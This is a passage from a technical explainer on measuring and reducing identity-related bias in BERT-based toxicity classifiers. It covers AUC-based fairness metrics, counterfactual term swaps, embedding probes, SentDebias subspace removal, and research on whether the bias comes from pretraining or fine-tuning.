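BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the probability that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about the group. It is low when the classifier tends to over-flag comments about the group. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless background comment. It is low when the classifier tends to miss abuse of the group. Both metrics compare toxic comments from one set with harmless comments from the other, so changing the proportion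 of toxic comments does not affect them.

For the eight comments, subgroup AUC is 1.0, since the toxic comments in the subgroup score 0.7 and 0.95 and the harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.6. BNSP AUC is also 1.0. BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of its four pairs a harmless subgroup comment scores higher than a toxic background comment. So the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments within the subgroup but still over-flags the subgroup. A threshold of 0.65 would classify every subgroup comment correctly, and 0.4 would do the same for the background, but no single threshold works for both.

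Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. Overall AUC was 0.940, but BPSN AUC was 0.780 for comments that mention white people, 0.801 for those that mention gay or lesbian people and 0.912 for those that mention Christians. BNSP AUC was 0.948 for comments that mention white people, so the classifier's main fault on these comments was over-flagging.

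### Average equality gaps

A classifier can also push a group's scores up without putting any toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order. To measure this, Borkan and colleagues compare harmless comments with harmless comments, and toxic with toxic. The negative average equality gap is

Negative AEG = ½ − Pr(background score > subgroup score),

where both scores come from randomly chosen non-toxic comments. The positive gap uses toxic comments instead. If the group named made no difference, each comment would be equally likely to score higher and the gap would be 0. The gap reaches 0.5 when the subgroup's comments always score higher and −0.5 when they always score lower.

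In the example, both harmless subgroup comments outscore both harmless background comments, so the negative gap is 0.5, the maximum. Among the toxic comments, the background comment wins one of the four comparisons (0.9 against 0.7), so the positive gap is 0.25. (Borkan and colleagues also give the gap as an integral, which they call equivalent, but it comes out with the opposite sign. Their published values follow the probability formula.)

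They tried all five metrics on simulated scores with known faults:

| Simulated fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too high, mostly toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
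| Toxic and harmless scores too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The second and third rows are identical, a property that pinned AUC lacked. The sixth row shows a disparity that the gap does not detect. Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.19 and 0.21, while two harmless subgroup comments score 0.05 and 0.35. The subgroup comment scores higher in half of the pairwise comparisons, so the gap is zero, yet a threshold of 0.3 would flag half the subgroup's harmless comments and none of the background's.

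The gaps also measure only how consistently one group scores higher, not by how much. If the two harmless subgroup comments in the main example scored 0.21 and 0.22 instead of 0.3 and 0.6, hardly any site would treat them differently from the background. BPSN AUC would improve to 1.0, but the negative gap would remain 0.5. For this reason, Czarnowska and colleagues place the gaps somewhere between a fairness metric and a significance test.

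### The score for the Kaggle competition

Five metrics for each of many groups make a long list, and a competition needs a single number. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to find classifiers with less unintended bias. Jigsaw reports that more than 3,000 teams entered and that the winners used BERT. The scoring combined the overall AUC with averages of the three group AUCs over nine identities:

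Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × [M(subgroup AUCs) + M(BPSN AUCs) + M(BNSP AUCs)]

M(m₁, …, m_N) = [(m₁^p + … + m_N^p) / N]^(1/p), with p = −5 and N = 9

M is a power mean. With p = 1 it would be the ordinary average, and a negative p gives low values more weight. Suppose eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75. The ordinary average is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. The penalty is fairly mild, because after the weight of 0.25, serious over-flagging of one group lowers a team's score by only about 0.01 compared with treating all nine equally well. The classifier in the eight-comment example would score 0.92.

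According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), a low power mean indicates bias towards at least one identity. It does not identify which one, and a classifier that performs equally poorly for every group would also have a low power mean despite having no disparity.

These averages remained in use after the competition. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) adopted them for 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses them. Software can compute them differently, which matters when comparing results. The grading code in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions for testing AI agents, rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating AUC, which reintroduces a fixed threshold of 0.5. For the eight comments, this lowers subgroup AUC from 1.0 to 0.75 because the harmless comment at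 0.6 now ties with the toxic ones.

### Swapping the group named

All the metrics so far compare one set of comments with another. A counterfactual test instead takes a single comment, changes the identity term and checks whether the score moves. The two versions are a counterfactual pair. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the gap for a comment x as the average change over all its permitted substitutions Φ(x), where f is the classifier's score:

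Gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

Their baseline classifier, a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments, scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" lowered the score to 0.46, with "Jewish" to 0.28, with "Christian" to 0.04 and with "straight" to 0.02. The average gap between the original score and these four is 0.78. For short, non-toxic comments from a real forum, the average gap was 0.14, which is still enough to move many comments across a threshold.

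Unlike the average equality gaps, this measure reflects how much scores change. Suppose the eight comments in the main example are four sentences, each written once with "gay" and once with "straight". One harmless pair then scores 0.3 and 0.1, and the other 0.6 and 0.2, so the average gap is 0.3. If the milder scores of 0.21 and 0.22 replaced 0.3 and 0.6, the average gap would be 0.065.

Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass this test and fail equalized odds, or the reverse. If "gay" appears only in comments about marriage and "Christian" only in comments about schools, a classifier could get all of these right and still misclassify a comment about gay people and schools, which the test set never contains. A counterfactual test would expose the problem. Conversely, a classifier that ignores identity terms has a gap of zero, but if it often misclassifies comments about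 marriage, its errors will fall on the comments about gay people. A classifier that gives every comment a score of 0.5 also passes the counterfactual test, so the gap is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied the same idea to names of people. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results. For a comment x with name n inserted, written x_n, they define four measures:

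- Score sensitivity is the average of f(x_n) − f(x) over all comments, for one name.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of f(x_n) across names, averaged over comments.
- Score range is the highest f(x_n) minus the lowest, averaged over comments.
- Label distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over names, where A is the set of comments flagged in their original form and B is the set flagged with the name inserted.

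For a toxicity classifier, the average range of scores across names was between 0.10 and 0.12. Some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. Despite these small average shifts, label distance ran from about 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the threshold, meaning that 10–40% of the comments flagged in at least one of the two versions were flagged in only one. Part of this difference may come from replacing a pronoun with any name. The range is better evidence that the particular name has an effect, because it compares names only with each other.

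### Pairs that should score differently

Counterfactual tests assume that changing the group or person named in a comment should not change its toxicity score, but sometimes it should. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". For identity terms, Garg and colleagues use "asymmetric" to describe pairs like "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not one. A classifier that scored both sentences the same would look fair on the test but would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

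Tests that swap one identity term for another can focus on comments that raters consider non-toxic. If a comment is toxic because it attacks a vulnerable group with a stereotype, most substitutions will make it less toxic, so equal scores would be wrong. Most substitutions in a harmless comment should leave it harmless. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it fails for "black power", which becomes a racist slogan when "white" replaces "black".

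Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that their baseline caught but a model trained to ignore identity terms missed. One of the authors judged that 27 of them, about a third, had asymmetric counterparts, meaning that the identity term contributed to the toxicity. The other 56 misses need a different explanation. Perhaps the baseline had flagged those comments only because they mentioned the group.

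Swapping identity terms can also produce nonsense. Changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" also requires changing "church" to "temple", and "black" may describe a car rather than a person. Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on comments of at most ten tokens (words or similar units), because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. This leaves longer comments, where context matters most, largely untested.

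### When the metrics disagree

Two metrics can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Surana compared a standard DistilBERT classifier with one trained with more weight on comments from rare groups. The standard version has a higher overall AUC (0.940 against 0.926), but the reweighted version has a higher BPSN AUC for every identity. Surana also calculated an error gap, the subgroup's total error rate minus the background's at a threshold of 0.5, and the results were mixed.

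| Comments mentioning | BPSN AUC, standard | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Error gap, standard | Error gap, reweighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 16.5 points | 12.6 points |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 9.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |
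| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 3.6 points | 4.1 points |

The scores of harmless comments about white people help explain the conflict. Reweighting lowered their average from 0.21 to 0.13, which improved BPSN AUC because most of them now rank well below toxic comments. But the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, so a site that automatically removes comments above 0.9 would delete far more of these harmless comments with the reweighted model, despite its better BPSN AUC. The reweighted model also gave many toxic comments about white people lower scores, so missed abuse probably contributed to the error gap too.

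The shares above 0.9 are stronger evidence than the error gaps. For white people, the error gap widened by 1.8 points, or about five of the 276 comments in the test set. A change that small could easily be due to chance.

Surana also checked calibration. Scores are calibrated if, among comments that score about 0.8, about 80% are toxic. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts a group's comments into bins by score and averages the mismatch, giving each bin weight according to its number of comments:

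ECE = Σ (share of comments in bin) × |share of bin that is toxic − average score in bin|

The standard classifier had an error of 0.010 on the background and between 0.039 and 0.144 on the eight identity groups. Some of this difference probably comes from the sizes of the groups. Surana spread only 83 comments about Jewish people over 15 bins. In a bin with five comments, the toxic share can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so it will rarely match the average score even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers fairness audits of medical risk models, computes the measure with two kinds of bins because the choice of bins is a known source of error. Comparing two classifiers on the same group is safer. For white people, reweighting tripled the excess over the background from 0.077 to 0.232, an increase that small bins can't explain.

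Czarnowska and colleagues found similar conflicts in a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. For "cis", a term for people who are not transgender, the false negative difference was large and the false positive difference was zero. The classifier often failed to recognise positive sentences about cis people but did not mistake negative ones for positive. The researchers recommend choosing metrics according to which error does the most harm in the intended use, and reporting at least one metric based on decisions and one based on scores.

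### Broad groups and small ones

Averages over broad groups can hide the groups that fare worst. In Garg and colleagues' example, the sentence scored 0.04 for Christians, 0.28 for Jews and 0.46 for Muslims. A single "religion" category would average 0.26, well below the score for Muslims. Group sizes also matter in real data. Surana's test set has 474 comments about Christians, 247 about Muslims and 83 about Jews, so a combined figure would mostly reflect results for Christians, the group that the classifier handles best.

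Some groups never appear in the results. The Kaggle score covers men, women, gay and lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people and people with mental illness, but not transgender people. Surana assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, so a comment about gay Muslims counts towards only one of the two groups, and there is no figure for gay Muslims as a group.

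Finer groups contain fewer comments, which makes their error rates less certain. As *KAISEN* stresses, only positive cases count towards a true positive rate, so the precision of a gap between two groups' rates depends on the number of positives in the smaller group, not on its total size.

The invented classifier from the opening section caught 80 of 100 toxic background comments and 48 of 60 toxic comments about Muslims, which is 80% of each. But the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the true rates could differ considerably in either direction. The 15-point gap in false positive rates, 20% against 5%, is much more certain. Its margin is about 7 points because the sample has more harmless comments.

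Surana estimates the uncertainty in each metric by bootstrapping: drawing 1,000 random samples with replacement from the test comments and recalculating the metric on each one. Surana leaves out groups with fewer than 50 comments and doesn't report BNSP AUC for groups with fewer than 50 toxic comments. As a result, BNSP AUC is missing for comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish and gay or lesbian people. These groups are among the most attacked, and BNSP AUC is the metric that would show whether the classifier misses the abuse.

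Templates can generate any number of sentences per group, but 1,500 similarly worded sentences provide less information than 1,500 independent comments would. Error bars calculated without accounting for this similarity will be too narrow.

The same formulas would work for the groups commenters belong to, instead of the groups mentioned in comments, but datasets rarely record who wrote each comment. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considers labelling only a sample of texts by group and expressing the uncertainty in the estimated bias with Bernstein bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

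Large samples are hard to obtain. To measure a false negative rate of about 20% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs nearly 700 toxic comments about a group. Civil Comments contains about 3,100 toxic comments that mention homosexuality, 530 that mention transgender people and 290 that mention heterosexual people.

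## How BERT embeddings carry identity information into the score

To see how a single word such as "gay" raises the score, one has to follow a sentence through the model, because error rates and AUCs describe only the classifier's output.

### From word pieces to a score

BERT's software splits a text such as "I am a gay man" into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words whole and breaks up rarer ones. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) shows comments in which "plz" has become "pl z" and "supremacist" has become "su pre mac ist". The software also adds a marker at the start of the text and pads short comments to a standard length, with a mask of ones and zeros that keeps the padding out of the calculation.

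Each piece begins with an embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the piece occurs. In BERT's standard version, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one, calculated from the old vector and a weighted mixture of the others. By the last layer, the vector for "gay" depends on the whole sentence, which is why researchers call it a contextual embedding.

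BERT can give "gay" different vectors in "I am a gay man" and "That's so gay". Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give the word the same vector in both sentences, so any distinction between the two uses has to come from the classifier built on top.

But they may not differ enough to prevent errors. Zhao and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on comments from Wikipedia, Twitter and a white supremacist forum, and looked at the harmless comments the classifiers flagged. In one, a man wrote that he was gay and that anyone who wanted to chat could comment. Another read "men and women are segregated in mosques".

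To score a comment, the classifier needs one vector for the whole text. It usually takes the final vector of the opening marker, which has by then absorbed information from every word. Call this summary vector h. The last layer multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The total is the logit, z, and a fixed formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w·h + b

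score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here is an invented example in which h has only two numbers. The first measures hostility and the second is 1 if the comment mentions gay people. The weights are w = (2, 1.6) and b = −3.

| Sentence | h | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| I am a tall man | (0.5, 0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| I am a gay man | (0.5, 1) | −0.4 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.3, a site would flag the second sentence and pass the first, though they are equally friendly, because the identity term adds 1.6 to the logit. The same addition would raise the logit of a very mild comment from −5 to −3.4 (a score of 0.01 to 0.03) and that of a plainly abusive one from 2 to 3.6 (0.88 to 0.97). Neither change crosses the threshold, so the comments most at risk of being flagged because of an identity term are harmless ones that already score a little below it.

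In a real model, information about identity is spread across hundreds of numbers, and no single number represents "gay". How much the word changes the score also depends on the rest of the sentence, because the model computes h through twelve layers in which the words affect one another.

### Frozen and fine-tuned embeddings

One can build such a classifier either by freezing BERT and training only the last layer (or a small network in its place), or by fine-tuning the whole model, so that the labelled comments also change the embeddings.

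If the embeddings are frozen, training can only reweight what pretraining encoded. That would be enough in the invented example, where changing the weights to (2, 0) gives the two sentences the same score. But if pretraining had produced a single number that rises both for insults and for mentions of gay people, no weight could separate the two. Fine-tuning could separate them by changing how the earlier layers calculate that number, but it could also mix them where pretraining had kept them separate.

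Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied how far reweighting can go, mainly with images. They trained a network to tell water birds from land birds on pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. On its worst group of test images, the network was right 73.8% of the time, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight, and retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set largely corrected this. They also ran tests on Civil Comments with BERT.

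The method failed on the hardest artificial images, where the misleading feature predicted the label perfectly and the real one was much harder to learn. In toxicity data, a classifier does see examples that break the link between the word "gay" and toxicity, since around four in ten of the Wikipedia training comments containing it are harmless. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found with medical data that a model can still rely on misleading features after its last layer has been retrained, even if it performs better on its worst groups.

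*SenSeI* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 500,000 comments, froze it, and trained a small network on its vectors. It then tested 50 versions of each test comment, each with a different identity term. The classifier's decision stayed the same across all 50 versions for only 62% of comments. This is a strict test, because a single changed decision fails a comment. If every swap had an independent 1% chance of changing the decision, only 61% of comments would pass. Still, training the small network with a penalty for uneven treatment raised the share to 77%, while balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell from 0.807 to 0.791. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from how the network used the vectors.

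TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators on TF-Hub Text Embeddings* shows how to compare three text embeddings by training a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments with each one, then calculating error rates by gender, religion, race, sexual orientation or disability. Two of the embeddings are pretrained, and the third assigns words random vectors. The random embedding is a useful baseline, but its classifier can still be biased because it can learn that the vector for "gay" tends to come with toxic labels, just as it could with a pretrained vector. Any disparity with random vectors must come from the labelled comments, so a larger disparity with pretrained vectors would point to pretraining.

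Whether a frozen or fine-tuned model is more accurate depends on the dataset. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested NV-Embed, a recent embedding model, on four hate speech datasets. On ToxiGen, a frozen NV-Embed with a linear classifier came within 2 percentage points of its fine-tuned version and beat a smaller fine-tuned model, E5, by about 3 points. On two other datasets, fine-tuned E5 did better. None of these studies trains the same model both ways and compares the disparities, so whether freezing makes a toxicity classifier fairer remains open.

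### Measuring intrinsic bias

Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model before it is trained to detect toxicity. The model doesn't produce toxicity scores yet, so researchers examine the words it predicts or its embedding vectors.

BERT is pretrained largely to guess hidden words, so fill-in-the-blank tests are a natural way to probe it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave RoBERTa templates such as "[identity] person is ___" for the 50 identity terms of Dixon and colleagues. They took the 20 most likely words for each blank, had a sentiment classifier rate how negative they were, and used the average as a measure of the model's bias against that term. They discarded predictions that were identity terms, since the sentiment classifier may be biased against those words too.

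Association tests use the vectors. One chooses two sets of words, say A for women and B for men, and calculates how much closer the vector for another word x lies to one set than to the other:

s(x, A, B) = average of cos(x, a) over A − average of cos(x, b) over B

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If words about careers have lower values than words about family, the model associates careers with men. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) makes the same comparison with words placed in simple sentences. Its effect size is 0 when there is no difference.

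A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an identity from the vectors. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained one to tell the vectors of words like "she" and "woman" from those of words like "he" and "man", and tested it on gendered words left out of the training data. They then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences without any gendered words. If the vectors held no stereotype, the probe's predictions would match the stereotypes half the time.

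A failed probe does not prove that the embeddings lack identity information. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a probe with an AUC of 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but only 0.70 on realistic text in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer clues, its AUC fell to 0.55, close to chance. The lack of clues explains much of the drop. If 70% of the sentences in each class contain no clue, then 49% of pairs with one sentence from each class contain none either, and the probe can do no better than chance on those pairs. Even a perfect probe would therefore reach an AUC of only 0.76.

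A successful probe also needs careful interpretation, since information in a vector need not affect the score. With the weights (2, 0) in the invented example, identity would not affect the score, but a probe could still recover it from the second number. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) gets closer to the score by measuring how a trained toxicity classifier associates identity terms with concepts such as negative sentiment. The researcher has to specify the groups in advance, and the choice of label matters even when the labels, such as "immigrants" and "expats", can describe the same people.

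Probes also show that fine-tuning changes the embeddings. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measures how much a model's vectors for biographies help to compress a list of the genders of the people described. Without the vectors, each entry takes one bit. With vectors from the last layer of BERT-base, the list shrinks by a factor of about 23. (The paper's formula has the ratio upside down, but the values are clear.) In the models tested, gender is easiest to recover from the final layer, which is also where h comes from.

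Fine-tuning the models to predict occupations sharply reduced the compression, in many cases to below that of a network that had started from random weights. Fine-tuning a toxicity classifier is more likely to preserve identity information, because identity terms help to predict the toxicity labels.

### Mentions of disability

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested a toxicity classifier and a pretrained model on the same phrases. They collected 56 phrases for people with and without disabilities and used guidelines from three American organisations to sort them into recommended phrases, such as "a blind person", and non-recommended ones, such as "a sight-deficient person".

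The toxicity test measured how much the Perspective score changed when each phrase replaced the pronoun in 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she". Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and non-recommended ones by 0.057. Part of the larger increase is appropriate, because the non-recommended list includes insults such as "a retarded person".

Short sentences fared much worse than the average of 0.007. "I am a person with mental illness." scored 0.62 and "I am a deaf person." scored 0.44, compared with 0.03 for "I am a tall person."

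For the intrinsic test, they gave BERT sentences such as "a deaf person is ___" and "my sibling who is deaf is ___", using only recommended phrases, and took its ten most likely words for each blank. They then put each word into "A person is ___" and scored that sentence with Google's sentiment model, so that any bias in the model against the disability phrase could not affect the score. The most frequent negative word was "punished", followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned".

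| Phrases about | Toxicity change, recommended | Toxicity change, non-recommended | Negative words from BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 | 34% |
| Short stature | 0.02 | 0.06 | 34% |
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 | 29% |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Physical disability | 0.00 | 0.02 | 23% |
| Unspecified disability | 0.00 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 | 19% |
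| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 | 19% |
| No disability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18% |
| Epilepsy | −0.01 | 0.02 | 16% |
| Cognitive disability | 0.00 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 | 9% |

Nine of the twelve disability categories produced a higher percentage of negative words than "a person without a disability", though two did so by only one percentage point. Several categories use a single phrase in a few templates, so small differences mean little. Some negative words may also be accurate, such as "sick" for someone who is chronically ill.

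The two tests differ on which groups fare worst. Phrases about mobility produced the most negative words from BERT but slightly lowered the toxicity score. Across the twelve disability categories, the two results for recommended phrases are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). This shows that a classifier's disparities cannot be inferred from a different model's word predictions. It doesn't rule out an effect of intrinsic bias on scores, because BERT was not part of the toxicity classifier tested.

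The labelled comments may also explain the toxicity scores. In Civil Comments, 21% of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness are toxic, compared with 8% overall. Hutchinson and colleagues balanced toxic and non-toxic comments and looked for words unusually common alongside mentions of mental illness. Besides medical terms, they found "homeless", "guns" and "drugs". A model trained on such text may associate mental illness with these subjects even in comments about neither crime nor poverty.

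The discussion so far concerns people whom a comment mentions, but Hutchinson and colleagues point out that these errors also disproportionately affect authors with disabilities, who are more likely to write about disability. *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* (2021) extended the analysis of BERT to disability in combination with other identities.

### Finding and subtracting an identity subspace

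If an identity term always moved a sentence's vector in roughly the same direction, one could find that direction and remove it. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SentDebias, a method based on this idea. It edits BERT's output vectors without changing BERT itself.

The method starts with sets of matching words, such as "man" and "woman", or "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". Liang and colleagues searched Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from *Friends* and spoken video reviews for sentences containing these words, then swapped in the alternatives. The sentences in each resulting set differ only in the group named. BERT turns each sentence into a vector.

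Next comes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most. Write hᵢⱼ for the vector of sentence i when it names group j, and μᵢ for the average over all versions of sentence i. Subtracting μᵢ removes what the versions share, such as their topic, and leaves the effect of the group:

V = {v₁, …, v_k} = the first k principal components of all the differences hᵢⱼ − μᵢ

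(The equation in the paper subtracts the average over all sentences that name group j. Taken literally, that would remove the difference between groups and keep the topics. The paper's listing of the algorithm has the subscript i, as here.)

The directions v₁ to v_k span the identity subspace. For a new sentence with vector h, SentDebias calculates the part of h that lies in this subspace, its projection, and subtracts it:

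h_V = ⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k

ĥ = h − h_V

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for the dot product. Steed and colleagues multiply h_V by a number γ before subtracting it, so they can remove part of the projection or add to it. The standard method uses γ = 1.

In the invented example, the ideal direction is v = (0, 1). The vector for "I am a gay man" is (0.5, 1). Its projection onto v is (0, 1), and subtracting that leaves (0.5, 0). The score falls from 0.40 to 0.12, the same as for the sentence about the tall man.

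Suppose PCA returns v = (0.6, 0.8) instead, because BERT's vectors also shift towards hostility when "gay" replaces "straight". Subtracting the projection then removes some real hostility too. The score of an abusive comment that mentions no group, with h = (2.5, 0), would drop from 0.88 to 0.15 unless the last layer were retrained on the new vectors.

Liang and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited vectors. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.1% on film review sentiment and from 91.3% to 90.6% on a question-answering task. The average size of the SEAT effect for gender fell from 0.354 to 0.256. The effect shrank in five of the six tests, but in the sixth, on gendered words and careers, it grew from 0.108 to 0.437 and changed sign. With simple templates instead of natural sentences, the average fell only to 0.298.

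They recommend removing an attribute only from sentences that should be neutral about it, since "she gave birth to me" is rightly about a woman. Because they could not identify neutral sentences automatically, they edited every sentence. Doing so would be a problem for toxicity classification, because a classifier has to distinguish "black power" from "white power". The subspace also reflects only the groups a text names, and removing it isn't designed to remove traces of the writer's dialect.

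### What linear removal leaves behind

After the subtraction, ĥ has no component along v₁ to v_k, and Liang and colleagues say that it therefore "contains no bias". That is true only if bias is defined as the component along those k directions. PCA picks the directions with the most variation, but information about a group can also be spread weakly across many other directions, and a linear probe may be able to combine it.

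Tokpo and colleagues found such traces after applying SentDebias to ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT. A simple linear classifier could still predict the gender associated with a stereotyped word almost as accurately as before, though with much lower confidence. SentDebias had only weakened the signal, and a classifier trained on the vectors can amplify a weak signal by giving it a larger weight.

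Even removing every linear trace would not be enough for all classifiers. Suppose that along some remaining direction, sentences about one group have the values −1 and 1 and sentences about another have −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, and no single cut-off separates them. But the squares are 1 and 9, so a network with a hidden layer could separate them easily. A classifier that has only a linear last layer on frozen vectors could not. (Later erasure methods aim for stronger guarantees.)

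Intrinsic metrics can fail to detect bias that remains after debiasing. On BERT-large, Tokpo and colleagues found that SentDebias reduced bias according to a test based on predicted words but increased it according to SEAT. The results were reversed for another method, Context-debias. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that most of the debiasing methods they tried left gender easy to recover. The main exception was pretraining BERT-large on text with the gendered words swapped, which reduced the compression in its last layer from 23.1 to 12.0.

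Fine-tuning changes the vectors from which the subspace was estimated, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate it again after every round. They warn that a debiased model can pick up new biases from the fine-tuning data, so starting with a less biased pretrained model does not necessarily make a toxicity classifier fairer.

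## Whether the disparity comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning

If a classifier links "gay" with toxicity mainly because of pretraining, the company that releases the pretrained model could fix the problem once for everybody who builds on it. If the link comes mainly from fine-tuning, each developer has to examine their own comments and labels.

In 2022, Steed and colleagues tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes in a pretrained model pass into the fine-tuned classifier and cause harmful errors. They concluded that the fine-tuning data matters much more. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, and part of it supports the opposite view.

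### The test on Wikipedia comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia set of just under 130,000 comments and calculated two measures for each of 50 identity terms. The intrinsic measure is the average negative sentiment of the words that RoBERTa predicts after phrases like "gay person is". For the extrinsic measure, they divided the false positive rate on comments that mention the term by the overall false positive rate and took the logarithm, so a value of 0 means no disparity. If a classifier flags 20% of harmless comments containing "gay" and 5% of all harmless comments, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39.

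They then changed the model or the data and checked whether the extrinsic numbers changed too. They tried four interventions:

- starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones, in ten separate runs
- adding random noise to RoBERTa's embeddings
- applying SentDebias, which subtracts an identity subspace, at strengths from −50 to 50 times the standard one
- removing some or all of the comments that mention an identity term from the fine-tuning data.

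The table compares the altered models with ordinary RoBERTa. A correlation near 1 means that the same terms fare worst in both models.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation with ordinary RoBERTa, intrinsic | Correlation with ordinary RoBERTa, extrinsic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

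Noise scrambled the intrinsic associations, but the fine-tuned classifier still made most of its errors on the same terms. The correlations don't measure the size of the disparities, since halving every disparity would still give a correlation of 1. The median disparity fell modestly with noise or without pretraining, but the largest ones, such as the disparity for "gay", did not shrink, and some may have grown.

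Steed and colleagues report results for SentDebias only on their second task, predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Even at 50 times the standard strength, the disparities correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" instead of "she".

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) used SentDebias to remove gender, racial or religious information from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, then fine-tuned the models to classify toxicity on Jigsaw's comments. For most of the models, removing information about an attribute did not improve most of the disparity measures for that attribute.

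### What the regression supports

To separate the two sources, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across identity terms. In simplified form it is

log(false positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (negative sentiment) + β₂ × (toxic share) + controls.
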